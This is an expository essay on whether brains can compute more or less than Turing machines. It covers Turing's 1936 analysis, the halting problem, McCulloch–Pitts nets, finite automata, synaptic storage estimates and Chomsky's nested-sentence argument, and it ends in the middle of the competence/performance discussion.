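# Brains and Turing machines: whether finite memory, concurrency, nondeterminism and senses change what can be computed

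## 1936: The Turing machine and what it leaves out of a brain

A Turing machine is an idealised computing device that uses a finite table of fixed rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1936, and it is still the standard definition of computation. It does one thing at a time and gets its whole input at the start. A brain differs from it in at least four ways: its memory is limited, many of its parts act at once, its components are noisy, and its senses keep delivering input. The question is whether these differences let a brain compute more functions than a Turing machine, restrict it to fewer, or only change how it computes the same ones.

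The Turing machine is an idealised version of a clerk doing sums by rote. Turing was not thinking of brains, or of electronic computers, which did not yet exist. In 1936 a "computer" was a person, and businesses, governments and research establishments employed many thousands of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) recounts.

Turing devised his machine to settle a problem in logic. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a method that would decide, for any formula of first-order logic (roughly, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some"), whether it is provable. They called this *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, the main problem of mathematical logic, and they expected a solution. To show that such a method exists, it is enough to produce one, but proving that none exists requires a definition of "method" precise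 enough to cover every candidate. Turing gave such a definition in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) and used it to show that no method solves the problem. The American logician Alonzo Church had published the same negative answer a few months earlier, using a very different definition. Church later gave the Turing machine its name in a review of Turing's paper.

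### How the machine works

The machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states, and its state and the scanned symbol determine what it does next: which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter. Formally, if Q is the set of states and Σ the alphabet, the rule table is a function δ from Q × Σ to Σ × {L, R} × Q. The machine stops when it enters a special "halt" state.

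A Turing machine that adds one to a binary number needs two working states, "seek" and "carry". The head starts on the leftmost digit. In "seek", it moves to the right end of the number. In "carry", it moves back to the left, changing each 1 to 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank, which it changes to 1.

| State | Scans 0 | Scans 1 | Scans blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| seek | keep 0, go right, seek | keep 1, go right, seek | keep blank, go left, carry |
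| carry | write 1, go left, halt | write 0, go left, carry | write 1, go left, halt |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven. Four steps take the head past the four digits, and a fifth brings it back from the blank to the last digit. The machine is now carrying. It turns the last two 1s into 0s, then turns the 0 before them into a 1 and halts. After eight steps, the tape reads 1100, which is twelve. The same six table entries work for a number with a billion digits, because the tape stores the digits.

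Turing's own machines were meant to print the digits of a real number forever. His first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end, and he considered a machine defective if it stopped producing digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* traces the halting version to Emil Post, who published a nearly identical device in the same year. Textbooks now mostly use the halting version.

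### Why Turing chose these assumptions

The ninth section of the paper asks what processes a person can possibly carry out in computing a number. Turing started from a clerk with squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book, and removed whatever he thought inessential. The second dimension of the page went first. People do use it in long multiplication, but he thought they could always manage without, so the page became a tape. (The logician Robin Gandy later complained that Turing had argued this "much too briefly".)

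Turing then places limits on the clerk. The clerk can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would differ too little for anyone to tell them apart. In a footnote, Turing treats a symbol as the patch of ink it leaves in a unit square, and measures the distance between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. An infinite set of symbols must then contain pairs that are arbitrarily close together. The restriction matters little, since a clerk who runs out of symbols can string several together, as we do with digits.

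The clerk also takes in only a bounded number of squares at a glance. In Turing's example, a reader cannot see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, and has to compare them figure by figure. For the same reason, the clerk's attention moves only a bounded distance at each step. A mark that a person recognises instantly may serve as a signpost, but finding "Theorem 157767733443477" in a very long paper is itself a small computation, and its steps have to be included in the model.

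The assumption most relevant to brains is that only finitely many of the clerk's "states of mind" matter. Turing gave the same reason as he had for symbols, that if there were infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the clerk would confuse them. Kurt Gödel later objected that a mind keeps developing. As with symbols, Turing softened the restriction by noting that a clerk who seems to need a more complicated state of mind can write more on the tape instead. For readers uneasy about states of mind, he also offered a version without them, in which the clerk does one step at a sitting and leaves a note with enough instructions to carry out the next step and write the next note. The progress of the work then depends only on the note and the tape.

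Turing said much less to justify the unlimited paper. The usual defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Turing machines repeats, is that a definition of computability should not exclude a function merely because somebody ran out of time or paper. Some functions therefore count as computable even though computing them would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

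So the clerk's mind corresponds to the rule table, which is finite, and only the paper is unlimited. Comparing a brain with a Turing machine therefore means comparing a finite system with a similar system that also has an endless supply of paper. Forgetting this makes the first of the four differences, finite memory, look stranger than it is.

The other three differences also come from modelling the machine on a clerk. A person works through a written sum one step at a time, and Turing split this work into operations so simple that each changes at most one symbol. The work is rote because it follows fixed rules. Turing did mention "choice machines", which wait at certain points for an outside operator to decide, but he set them aside. His machines started with a blank tape. In the later standard version, the tape starts with a finite block of symbols and the machine receives no further input,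 just as a clerk doesn't expect the figures in a sum to change partway through.

### Computable functions and the universal machine

A function is computable if some Turing machine produces its value for every input after finitely many steps. Adding one is computable, as the table above shows, and so is the function that gives the nth decimal digit of π. Most functions are not computable, because each machine is a finite table and all such tables can be put in a numbered list, but there are too many functions from whole numbers to whole numbers to list this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) concludes that digital computers, too, can compute only a tiny portion of all functions.

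One machine simulates another if it gives the same output for every input, even if it takes different steps or runs at a different speed. Meteorologists use the word more loosely when they simulate the weather, since their output only approximates what the weather does. The difference matters for brains because a program that matches a brain's behaviour to within some margin of error may simulate it in the looser sense but not the strict one.

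Turing's most important construction was a single machine that simulates all the others. He first turned each rule in a machine's table into a short string of letters, with the state written as D followed by a run of As and the symbol as D followed by a run of Cs. Semicolons separate the rules. Replacing each character with a digit turns the table into one large whole number. The universal machine starts with the table's text at the beginning of its tape. Further along, it records the simulated machine's tape contents, head position and state. It repeatedly finds the state and scanned symbol in the latest record, searches for the rule that begins with that pair, and writes a new record with that rule's change made. These steps consist entirely of searching, marking, comparing and copying, and Turing gave a table for each of these operations.

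One machine with a fixed number of states can therefore simulate machines with far more states, because it keeps their rules on the tape. This is the idea behind a computer that runs different programs without rewiring. A machine's table can also be the input to another machine, and the limits of computation follow quickly from this.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops on that input. A person can often tell, as with the adding machine, which stops on every number, or a program whose only instruction is "go right", which never stops. Solving the problem requires one method that is right in every case, and no Turing machine can carry out such a method. The proof is by contradiction.

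1. Suppose a Turing machine H exists which takes any program p and input x, always stops, and prints "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs for ever.
2. Use H as a part of a new machine, D. Given a program p, D copies it and runs H on the pair (p, p), to find out whether p stops when its own text is its input. If H prints "yes", D enters an endless loop. If H prints "no", D stops.
3. D is an ordinary Turing machine, so it has a text of its own. Call the text d, and run D on d.
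4. If D stops, then H printed "no" for (d, d), which means that D does not stop on d. If D runs for ever, then H printed "yes", which means that D stops on d. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

Running the program does not get around this. An observer who only watches it run will eventually see it stop if it does, but can never conclude that it will run forever.

The halting problem got its name and modern form after 1936, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Church–Turing thesis credits it to Martin Davis in the early 1950s. Turing asked which machines go on printing digits for ever. He imagined a machine that works through the whole numbers and tests whether each describes a machine that prints for ever. It copies the first digit from the first machine that passes, the second digit from the second, and so on. When it reaches its own number, it cannot reject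 it, because it is designed to print for ever. But if it accepts the number, it must calculate its own next digit, and it gets stuck because its instruction for finding that digit is to calculate it and write it down. Turing knew of a shorter proof but avoided it because he thought it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

### Two theses that share a name

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can calculate by a step-by-step method. A method counts if it has finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps if followed without error, needs only pencil and paper, and requires no insight or ingenuity.

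The evidence for the thesis is very good. Nobody has found a method of this kind that a Turing machine cannot follow, and Church's definition and several others turned out to pick out exactly the same functions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the logician Georg Kreisel noted, the definitions could all share a systematic error. Turing's analysis of the clerk is better support because it is based directly on what calculating is like. Before it appeared, Gödel had found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", by Church's own account. Some logicians, including Saul Kripke, have since argued that the thesis can be proved mathematically, though Turing thought that every argument for it must ultimately appeal to intuition.

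The physical Church–Turing thesis is the stronger claim that no physical system can compute a function that Turing machines cannot. Computing such a function is called hypercomputation. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each published a version of the thesis in 1985.

The first thesis does not entail the second. Turing's premises concern limits on what a human clerk can tell apart, take in at a glance and hold in mind, and other physical systems need not share those limits. An archived version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* attributes the gap to the basic operations, since a machine's might include some that no unaided person can perform.

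An imaginary device, the accelerating Turing machine, shows that the gap is at least a logical one. It takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. It could write 0 on an answer square, then simulate a program and change the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two moments, it seems, the square shows whether the program ever stops, which no ordinary Turing machine can work out for every program.

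Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, rejects the example. He points out that an infinite series of steps has no last step, so the description of the steps does not determine what the answer square shows after all of them. One can add a rule that the square keeps whatever the machine last did to it, but he argues that a machine with such a rule could also be set to report things that do not exist, such as the highest natural number. He concludes that such machines are impossible in the actual world. He may well be right, but his conclusion depends on an argument about time, infinity and causation, and nothing in Turing's account of the clerk would have established it.

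Müller also disputes the philosopher Jack Copeland's long-held view that the 1936 thesis concerned only human calculators. He argues that Church and Turing probably meant it to cover machines as well, citing a 1947 lecture in which Turing described "rule of thumb" processes and "machine" processes as the same thing. The dispute matters little for brains, because even if Turing did intend the thesis to cover machines, that claim still needs support that an analysis of pencil-and-paper work cannot give.

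Several well-known writers have missed this. John Searle wrote in 1992 that, given Church's thesis, it follows "trivially" that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain, provided that they have a precise enough description as a set of steps. His conclusion depends on that condition, and whether brains meet it is a question about neurons and physics that Church's thesis does not address. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the physical thesis as an open question, which gives no reason to think either that brains break it or that they obey it.

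### One tape or several

The basic Turing machine has one tape and one head. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, studied machines with several tapes, each with its own head, where the heads move independently under one finite control. Such a machine can write on five tapes in a single step, but it cannot compute anything that a one-tape machine cannot.

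A single-tape machine can imitate one with several tapes by treating the tapes as if they lay side by side, with each column of squares becoming one square of the single tape. Each symbol on the single tape records the symbols in that column and marks any that are under a head. For two tapes that use 0, 1 and blank, each tape contributes six possibilities (three symbols, marked or unmarked), so the new alphabet has 36 symbols, which is clumsy but finite. To imitate one step of the original machine, the single-tape machine sweeps its head across the used part of the tape and records the marked symbols in its state. There are only finitely many combinations of these symbols, so finitely many states are enough. The machine then looks up the rule and sweeps back, changing the symbols and moving the marks.

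The imitation gives the same answers as the original machine but can take more steps. After t steps of the original, no head has moved more than t squares from where it began, so a sweep takes at most some fixed multiple of t steps. If the original runs for T steps, and T is at least the length of the input, the imitation takes at most a fixed multiple of T² steps. A million steps may become something like a million million.

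Simulation arguments about networks, parallel processes and other systems all follow this construction. The Turing machine writes down the system's complete state as a finite string, works through it piece by piece, and produces the string for the next moment. This works whenever the state has a finite description and a computable rule gives the next state. When a Turing machine seems unable to simulate a system, one of those two conditions has usually failed.

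Palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, show that no construction can avoid the squared slowdown in general. A two-tape machine can check a string of n symbols in about 3n steps by copying it to the second tape, rewinding one head, and comparing the two copies in opposite directions. A one-tape machine can compare the first symbol with the last, then the second with the second-last, and so on, but moving back and forth takes about n²/2 steps. For a million symbols, that is five hundred billion steps instead of three million. No one-tape program can improve on this by more than a constant factor. *Time lower bound for palindromes* (2008), a set of course notes, gives the intuition that the symbols to compare lie far apart and the head can carry only a little information on each trip.

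The proof makes "a little information" exact. It uses inputs made of a block of n/4 binary digits, then n/2 filler symbols, then the first block reversed. For any boundary between two squares in the filler, the crossing sequence is the list of states the machine is in each time its head crosses that boundary. This list contains everything the machine carries from one side to the other, according to *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2013), which presents a result of Fred Hennie's. If two different inputs had the same crossing sequence, joining the left part of one to the right part of the other would produce a string that is not a palindrome. The machine would still accept it, because neither side of the tape would behave any differently. All 2^(n/4) inputs must therefore have different crossing sequences at that boundary.

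A machine with q states has fewer than q^m possible lists shorter than m, so for most of the inputs the list must have a length proportional to n. The same holds at each of the n/2 boundaries in the filler, and every crossing takes a step. Adding up the crossings gives an average running time of at least roughly n²/(16 log₂ q). Extra states can improve the constant factor, but the running time still grows at least as fast as n².

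Lipton (2010), in *old ideas and lower bounds on sat*, believes that Hennie was the first to prove a bound of this kind; Barzdins and Freivalds published independent proofs in 1965. *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (2022) reports that Wolfgang Maass later showed the bound still holds if the one-tape machine can guess and accepts whenever at least one sequence of guesses succeeds. The machine takes this long because it must carry everything past the same point on a single tape.

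### Three ways a difference could matter

A brain could differ from a Turing machine, first, by computing fewer functions. If the adding machine has room for only eight binary digits, it can add one to every number up to 11111110, but adding one to 11111111 requires a ninth digit. The machine therefore computes "add one" only for numbers below 11111111, and no change to its rules can remove that limit.

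The opposite possibility is that the brain computes more functions than Turing machines can. For this to be true, the brain would have to produce the right value, for every input, of some function that no Turing machine computes. Being quick, creative, or good at problems that defeat present software would not be enough. A device that settled every case of the halting problem would qualify. In 1939 Turing defined "oracle machines", which consult an outside source for such answers, but he did not propose building them.

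The remaining possibility is that two systems compute the same functions but differ in running time, memory use, the order of events or what they do before they finish. For example, the two-tape machine recognises palindromes faster than the one-tape machine. Another example is a system in which every cell updates at the same instant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a universal Turing machine cannot perform that update as a single step, but it can still calculate what the cells will do. These differences matter in practice, because an animal that needs the square of the available time to recognise a predator will recognise it too late.

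A Turing machine with several tapes does many things at once and is faster than a single-tape machine, but it computes exactly the same functions. Much of the argument about brains and Turing machines goes wrong by mistaking a difference in speed for a difference in what can be computed. A brain does many things at once and a single-tape Turing machine does not, but that alone does not show that the brain can compute anything the machine cannot.

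## 1943–1959: Neural networks with a fixed amount of memory

Memory was the first of the four differences that anyone made precise. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught logician of about twenty, did so in a 1943 paper mainly about logic, which set out to show how nerve cells could carry out reasoning. McCulloch had already read Turing's paper, and their model was, in effect, a Turing machine without its tape. According to *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (Piccinini, 2004), nobody before them, Turing included, had used the mathematical notion of computation in a theory of the brain.

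### Neurons that are either on or off

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, made five assumptions. A neuron either fires or doesn't fire. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory inputs (its threshold) are active together. One active inhibitory input is enough to stop it. The only significant delay is at the synapse, the junction between two neurons, so the whole net moves in equal time steps. The wiring never changes. Which neurons fire at one step therefore depends only on input from the senses and on which neurons fired at the step before.

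Their worked example is an illusion. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat; if it stays there longer, the person feels cold. A net with a heat receptor, a cold receptor and four further neurons reproduces this:

- The *relay* fires one step after the cold receptor.
- The *gap* neuron fires if, one step earlier, the relay fired and the cold receptor did not.
- The *heat* neuron, whose firing stands for the sensation of heat, fires one step after either the heat receptor or the gap neuron.
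- The *cold* neuron has a threshold of two and fires one step after the relay and the cold receptor fire together.

| Step | Cold object touches for one step | Cold object touches for two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cold receptor | cold receptor |
| 1 | relay | cold receptor, relay |
| 2 | gap | relay, **cold** |
| 3 | **heat** | gap |
| 4 | nothing | **heat** |

McCulloch and Pitts wanted the longer touch to produce only cold, but the last row shows that their formulas also give a flash of heat once the object has gone. They don't mention it. The flash is harmless here, and it illustrates the advantage of their method, which lets anyone work out exactly what such a net will do, including things its designers did not intend.

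This net loses all trace of an input within a few steps. A net needs a loop to keep information for longer. Suppose one neuron fires when a bell and food arrive together, and also whenever it fired at the previous step. After a single pairing it fires forever, and if a second neuron responds to the bell only while the first is active, the net has learned to react to the bell. McCulloch and Pitts used a circuit of this kind to prove that loops can replace synapses that change with experience, so assuming fixed wiring restricts the model less than it seems to. They proved similar equivalences for other assumptions, such as inhibition that only raises a threshold. The replacement net gives the same results, though perhaps later. They said they did not think real brains learn this way.

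A short remark near the end of the paper compares nets with Turing machines. A net with a tape, scanners to read it, and some means of moving and writing can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. Its neurons do the job of the machine's finite rule table. Without a tape, nets with loops can compute some of those numbers, "but no others, and not all of them".

McCulloch and Pitts call this "easily shown" and give no proof. The same passage mistakenly lists primitive recursiveness as equivalent to Turing's definition, although some computable functions are not primitive recursive. The remark about nets is correct, but later writers have often remembered only half of it. Piccinini quotes a typical claim that the 1943 paper proved that enough of these neurons, suitably wired, can perform any computation a digital computer can. The paper contains no such proof, and McCulloch and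 Pitts knew that the nets alone were weaker than Turing machines.

### What the nets can recognise

The logician Stephen Kleene worked out how much weaker these networks are than Turing machines in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951), during a summer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He found the 1943 treatment of loops obscure and started again. He published a revised version of his memorandum in 1956, the date usually given for the theorem.

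Kleene asked which patterns of past input a net can detect, where detecting a pattern means that a chosen neuron fires if the pattern has occurred and not otherwise. If the pattern concerns only a fixed stretch of recent time, the answer is nearly all of them. With two input neurons and three steps there are 2⁶ = 64 possible histories, and a pattern is any selection from these, which makes 2⁶⁴ patterns. Kleene builds one neuron for each history in the selection and one more that fires if any of those did. The result arrives two steps late. (Patterns that include total silence need a small exception, because a neuron in these nets cannot fire without excitation.)

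Patterns that can stretch back indefinitely are harder. Kleene's answer was that a net can detect exactly those he called "regular", a name he was not attached to, since he invited readers to suggest a better one. In today's terms these are the regular languages, sets of symbol strings that one can build from finite sets by three operations:

1. Combine two sets, so that a string may come from either.
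2. Join a string from one set to a string from another.
3. Repeat, joining together any number of strings from one set, including none.

The pattern "any number of a's, then any number of b's" is regular because it can be built by repeating a, repeating b, and joining the results. "An even number of b's" is also regular, and to recognize it a machine only has to remember whether the count so far is even or odd.

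A machine with fixed memory can handle inputs of any length. For example, it can add one to a binary number of any length if it receives the digits from right to left and can output each digit of the answer as it goes, because it only has to remember whether it is carrying. An adding machine that runs out of squares at eight digits fails because it has to store the number, not because the addition itself needs much memory.

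Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, described machines with finite memory without reference to neurons. They thought Turing machines were too general to model actual computers, because no one can say in advance how much tape a calculation will use. They also doubted that the extra power mattered much, because so few of the functions it makes available come up in practice. Their finite automaton has a finite set of states S, a starting state s₀, a set F of states that count as "yes", and a table M that gives a new state for each pair of state and symbol. It reads a string once from left to right and answers "yes" if it ends in a state in F. A net of n on-off neurons fits this definition, with each combination of firing neurons as one state, so it has at most 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 for ten neurons.

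Unlike a Turing machine's table, M gives only a new state, with nothing to write and no choice of direction. Rabin and Scott also considered an automaton that can move back and forth over its input but cannot write. They found, to their surprise, that it recognises nothing a one-way automaton cannot. A one-way machine can imitate it by keeping a summary of the part of the input already read. For each state in which the two-way machine might re-enter that part, the summary lists the state in which it would come out, if any. It also records the state in which the machine first left that part. If the two-way machine has N states, there are at most (N + 1)^(N + 1) such summaries, so the one-way machine needs only a finite number of states. Rereading therefore saves states but does not add computing power. A Turing machine is more powerful because it can write on a tape that never runs out.

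### Why fixed memory cannot match a's with b's

It can be proved in a few lines that no finite automaton can check whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in aaabbb. This is the standard example of what finite automata cannot do.

1. Suppose a machine with N states can do it. Consider the N + 1 strings that contain no a's, one a, two a's and so on up to N a's.
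2. The machine has only N states, so at least two of these strings leave it in the same state. Call their lengths i and j, with i different from j.
3. Now follow each string with i b's. The machine starts this second part in the same state both times and reads the same symbols, so it ends in the same state and gives the same answer.
4. But i a's followed by i b's deserves a "yes", and j a's followed by i b's deserves a "no". The machine gets one of them wrong.

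Rabin and Scott prove the same thing for strings with the same number of 0s on each side of a 1. Similar arguments apply to palindromes of any length and correctly nested brackets. A Turing machine can recognize all of these. For the a's and b's, it can cross off one of each, go back, and repeat until it runs out of one or both.

The argument doesn't depend on how the machine works, so cleverer wiring won't help. But it also doesn't show that the machine will fail on any string it is likely to receive. If no string has more than K a's, 2K + 2 states are enough. For a million a's that is 2,000,002 states, and 21 on-off neurons have 2,097,152 combinations. A real circuit would need more neurons to move from each combination to the correct next one. The machine must still fail on some longer string, but each added neuron can double the length at which failures begin.

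A Turing machine can recognise everything a finite automaton can, without ever writing on its tape. The reverse is false, as the example of the a's and b's shows. If a brain has finitely many states, its limited memory therefore makes it strictly less powerful than a Turing machine, and the same is true of every laptop.

### Halting is decidable for finite devices

A second consequence of fixed memory is that it is possible to find out whether a device ever stops, which at first seems to contradict Turing. If a device has N states, receives nothing from outside once it has started, and always goes from a given state to the same next one, running it for N steps is enough. If it hasn't stopped by then, the sequence of states it has been in is N + 1 long, counting the one it started in. Only N different states exist, so at least one appears twice. After the second visit to that state, the device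 must repeat what it did after the first, so it keeps returning there and never stops.

A Turing machine with two working states and three tape symbols, confined to eight squares, has a fixed amount of memory. It has 2 states, 8 possible head positions and 3⁸ tape contents, which makes 104,976 situations. If it is still running after that many steps, it will never stop.

Turing's theorem still holds because it concerns machines with an endless tape. The full situation of such a machine includes the contents of its tape, so the number of possible situations is unlimited. A machine that keeps adding one to the number on its tape runs forever without returning to an earlier situation, so someone waiting for a repeat would wait forever.

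With this method, the checker must store a copy of the device's current state and a count that can reach N, each of which takes as much memory as the device has. A Turing machine has enough memory to do this for a device of any size. The device does not have enough to do it for itself, so it cannot carry out the step in Turing's proof where a machine runs the checker on its own description.

Rabin and Scott proved a related result for automata that do receive input. They showed that a finite number of tests can determine whether an automaton answers "no" to every string. If an automaton with N states accepts any string at all, it accepts one shorter than N symbols. This is because an accepted string of N or more symbols takes the automaton through some state twice, and cutting out the symbols read between those two visits leaves a shorter string that it also accepts. They also showed that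 two automata always give the same answers if they agree on every string shorter than the product of their numbers of states.

### How much a brain might store

All of this depends on N being finite, and brains are not made of on-off neurons with fixed wiring. Neuroscientists generally look for long-term memory in the strengths of synapses, which vary by degrees. If a synapse's strength could vary in infinitely fine steps, that one synapse could in principle store any amount of information.

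Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to estimate how finely synapses are graded in strength. They used electron microscopy to reconstruct a block of tissue measuring 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre from the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories. Many of the synapses in it sit on spines, small bulbs on the receiving branch of a neuron, and stronger synapses have larger spine heads. Occasionally one incoming fibre makes two synapses on the same branch. These two synapses have had the same history of signals, so they would be the same size if experience set their strengths perfectly, and any difference in their size measures how imprecise that process is.

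Across 17 such pairs, from three rats, the typical spread in size within a pair was 8.3% of the pair's average, for small and large spines alike. The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that about 26 sizes fit into that range if an observer must be able to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in perception research. Each synapse could therefore store about 4.7 bits, since 2^4.7 is about 26.

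The figure depends only slightly on that threshold, since requiring 76% still gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. A greater worry is that the estimate rests on so few pairs, all from one region in one species. It is also meant as a minimum, because errors in measuring the spines can make the process look less precise than it is. But the brain may not be able to use all of this precision, at least not quickly, because synapses often fail to release any transmitter when a signal arrives. At a synapse that responds one time in ten and receives one signal a second, averaging out the noise from these failures alone would take nearly 22 minutes.

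Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, did not use the threshold. They sorted 288 spine heads into bins as wide as the typical mismatch within a pair and counted the bins that contained any. They found 24 sizes, give or take about 5. If every size were equally common, 24 sizes would give 4.59 bits, but some are more common than others, so the observed figure is 4.1 bits. The study reanalysed the same block of tissue, so its agreement with the earlier result is weaker evidence than agreement from new tissue would be. It also used different inputs, a typical mismatch of 12% and a range of 163 to 1, and these two changes push the number of sizes in opposite directions.

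Getting from one synapse to a whole brain takes some nerve. As the title of their preprint indicates, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2022), in *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus*, found that capacity differs even within the hippocampus. The number of human synapses is uncertain too. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collected published estimates that run from 30 to 138 billion neurons, with 1,000 to 30,000 synapses each, and halved the product because every synapse belongs to two neurons. Applying 4.7 bits to each synapse gives these totals:

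| Estimate | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Total synapses | Storage in bits | Storage in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 billion | 1,000 | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 7 × 10¹³ | 9 |
| Middle | 86 billion | 10,000 | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 250 |
| High | 138 billion | 30,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 1,200 |

These totals are incomplete. Brains grow new synapses and lose old ones, so a synapse's location can carry information as well as its strength, as *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains. In Nowinski's simplest full description, recording which neurons a synapse joins takes 14 bytes, or 112 bits, about 24 times as much as recording its strength. That figure is the size of a written record, and a brain couldn't rewire itself freely enough to use all of it as memory. The structural plasticity paper also distinguishes between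 what an ideal observer could read from the synapses and what a network can store and reliably retrieve. The second quantity is more relevant to an animal's memory.

A memory of 2 × 10¹⁵ bits, the middle estimate, has 2^(2 × 10¹⁵) possible states, a number with about 600 trillion digits. By comparison, the number of atoms in the observable universe is usually estimated to have about 80 digits.

Could the true number still be infinite, if synapses and voltages had ever finer gradations that nobody has measured? Noise in neurons probably blurs such gradations long before physics forbids them, but physics appears to set a ceiling too. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, reasoning from the thermodynamics of black holes, proposed a limit on the information that any region can contain. For a system of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R, the limit in bits is

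I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. A brain of 1.5 kilograms, with E = mc² and a radius of 6.7 centimetres, comes out at about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

That is more than 10²⁷ times the middle estimate, so the bound is useless as a guide to how much anyone can remember. It counts every physical difference, down to the arrangement of particles inside atoms. It is also theoretical, and nobody has measured anything close to it. But the comparison with Turing machines doesn't depend on the exact value. If the bound holds, a brain has finitely many distinguishable states, even if the synapse estimates are wrong by a factor of a billion billion.

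### Why nobody can wait for a brain to repeat itself

In principle, then, the halting argument covers an isolated, deterministic brain, which must stop or return to an earlier state within N steps. But N has 600 trillion digits. A brain that had changed state every thousandth of a second since the Big Bang would have taken about 4 × 10²⁰ steps, a number with only 21 digits.

A repeat could come sooner, since N steps is the worst case. If each state's next state were picked at random and then fixed, the first repeat would typically come after roughly the square root of N steps, a number with 300 trillion digits, half as many as N.

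The argument stops being practical for networks far smaller than a brain. A hundred on-off neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years to go through them all. A real brain also does not meet the argument's conditions. It constantly receives new input, and its components are noisy, so even if it returned to an earlier state, it could behave differently the next time.

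## 1956 onwards: Why a finite brain is described as if its memory had no limit

A brain with finitely many distinguishable states is a finite automaton, however large. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, accepts this for any brain working without outside aids, in so far as the theory of computation can describe its power at all. Yet hardly anyone who studies language or arithmetic describes people as finite automata. Linguists and psychologists usually write rules that work for inputs of any length, and treat limited memory as a separate fact about the people who follow them. Researchers disagree about whether this is only a convenience, or whether calling the brain a finite automaton leaves out something true about it.

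### Sentences inside sentences

The linguist Noam Chomsky began the dispute with a paper in 1956 and his book *Syntactic Structures* in 1957. English has paired words, such as "if" and "then" or "either" and "or", that can have a whole sentence between them. That sentence may contain a pair of its own, as in "If either the rain stops or the wind drops, then we will sail." A speaker must complete the most recently opened pair first, so a machine that checks such sentences must keep track of which pairs are open. If any number can be open at once, the argument about a's and b's applies, and no finite automaton can distinguish English sentences from all other strings of words.

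The argument fails if nobody ever has more than some fixed number of pairs, d, open at once. With two kinds of pair, there are then 2^(d+1) − 1 possible lists of open pairs, and an automaton with roughly one state for each list can keep track of them. That is 15 lists when d is 3 and 2,097,151 when d is 20. Chomsky saw this and answered that such an automaton would be too complicated to be of much interest. The grammar without a limit needs one rule for each kind of pair, whatever the depth. It also explains why people who understand the pairs at one level understand them at the next.

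Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, bases a definition on a similar contrast. Choi holds that a system knows a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of different correct answers it can give grows without bound. By this definition, a circuit that adds two n-bit numbers does not know addition, because doubling n roughly doubles the number of gates. A written method does, because the same few rules work for numbers of any length and Choi does not count working memory as part of the description. A brain has a fixed size, like the circuit, so it counts as knowing addition only if someone can say which part of it is the rule and which part is working memory.

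Chomsky later named the two sides competence and performance. Competence is what a speaker knows about the language, including rules that set no limit on sentence length. Performance is what the speaker manages to say or understand with the memory and attention available.

Human performance breaks down after a few levels of nesting. "The cheese the rat ate was stale" is easy to understand. "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was stale" takes effort, and most people give up on "The cheese the rat the cat the dog bit chased ate was stale", which has three clauses nested inside the main one. Fred Karlsson reported in 2007 that, in examples from seven European languages, writers went no deeper than three levels and speakers hardly ever went beyond one. Edward Gibson and James Thomas found in 1999 that when a sentence had two nested clauses, readers rated a version with a missing verb no worse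 than the complete one.

These failures could mean that people have a rule that works at any depth but run out of memory to apply it, or that they have an automaton with states for only about three levels. Better evidence for the rule is that a patient reader, using pencil and paper as extra memory, can pair the nouns and verbs in the last sentence about the cheese without learning any more English. A sceptic can answer that pairing words on paper is a different skill from understanding speech.

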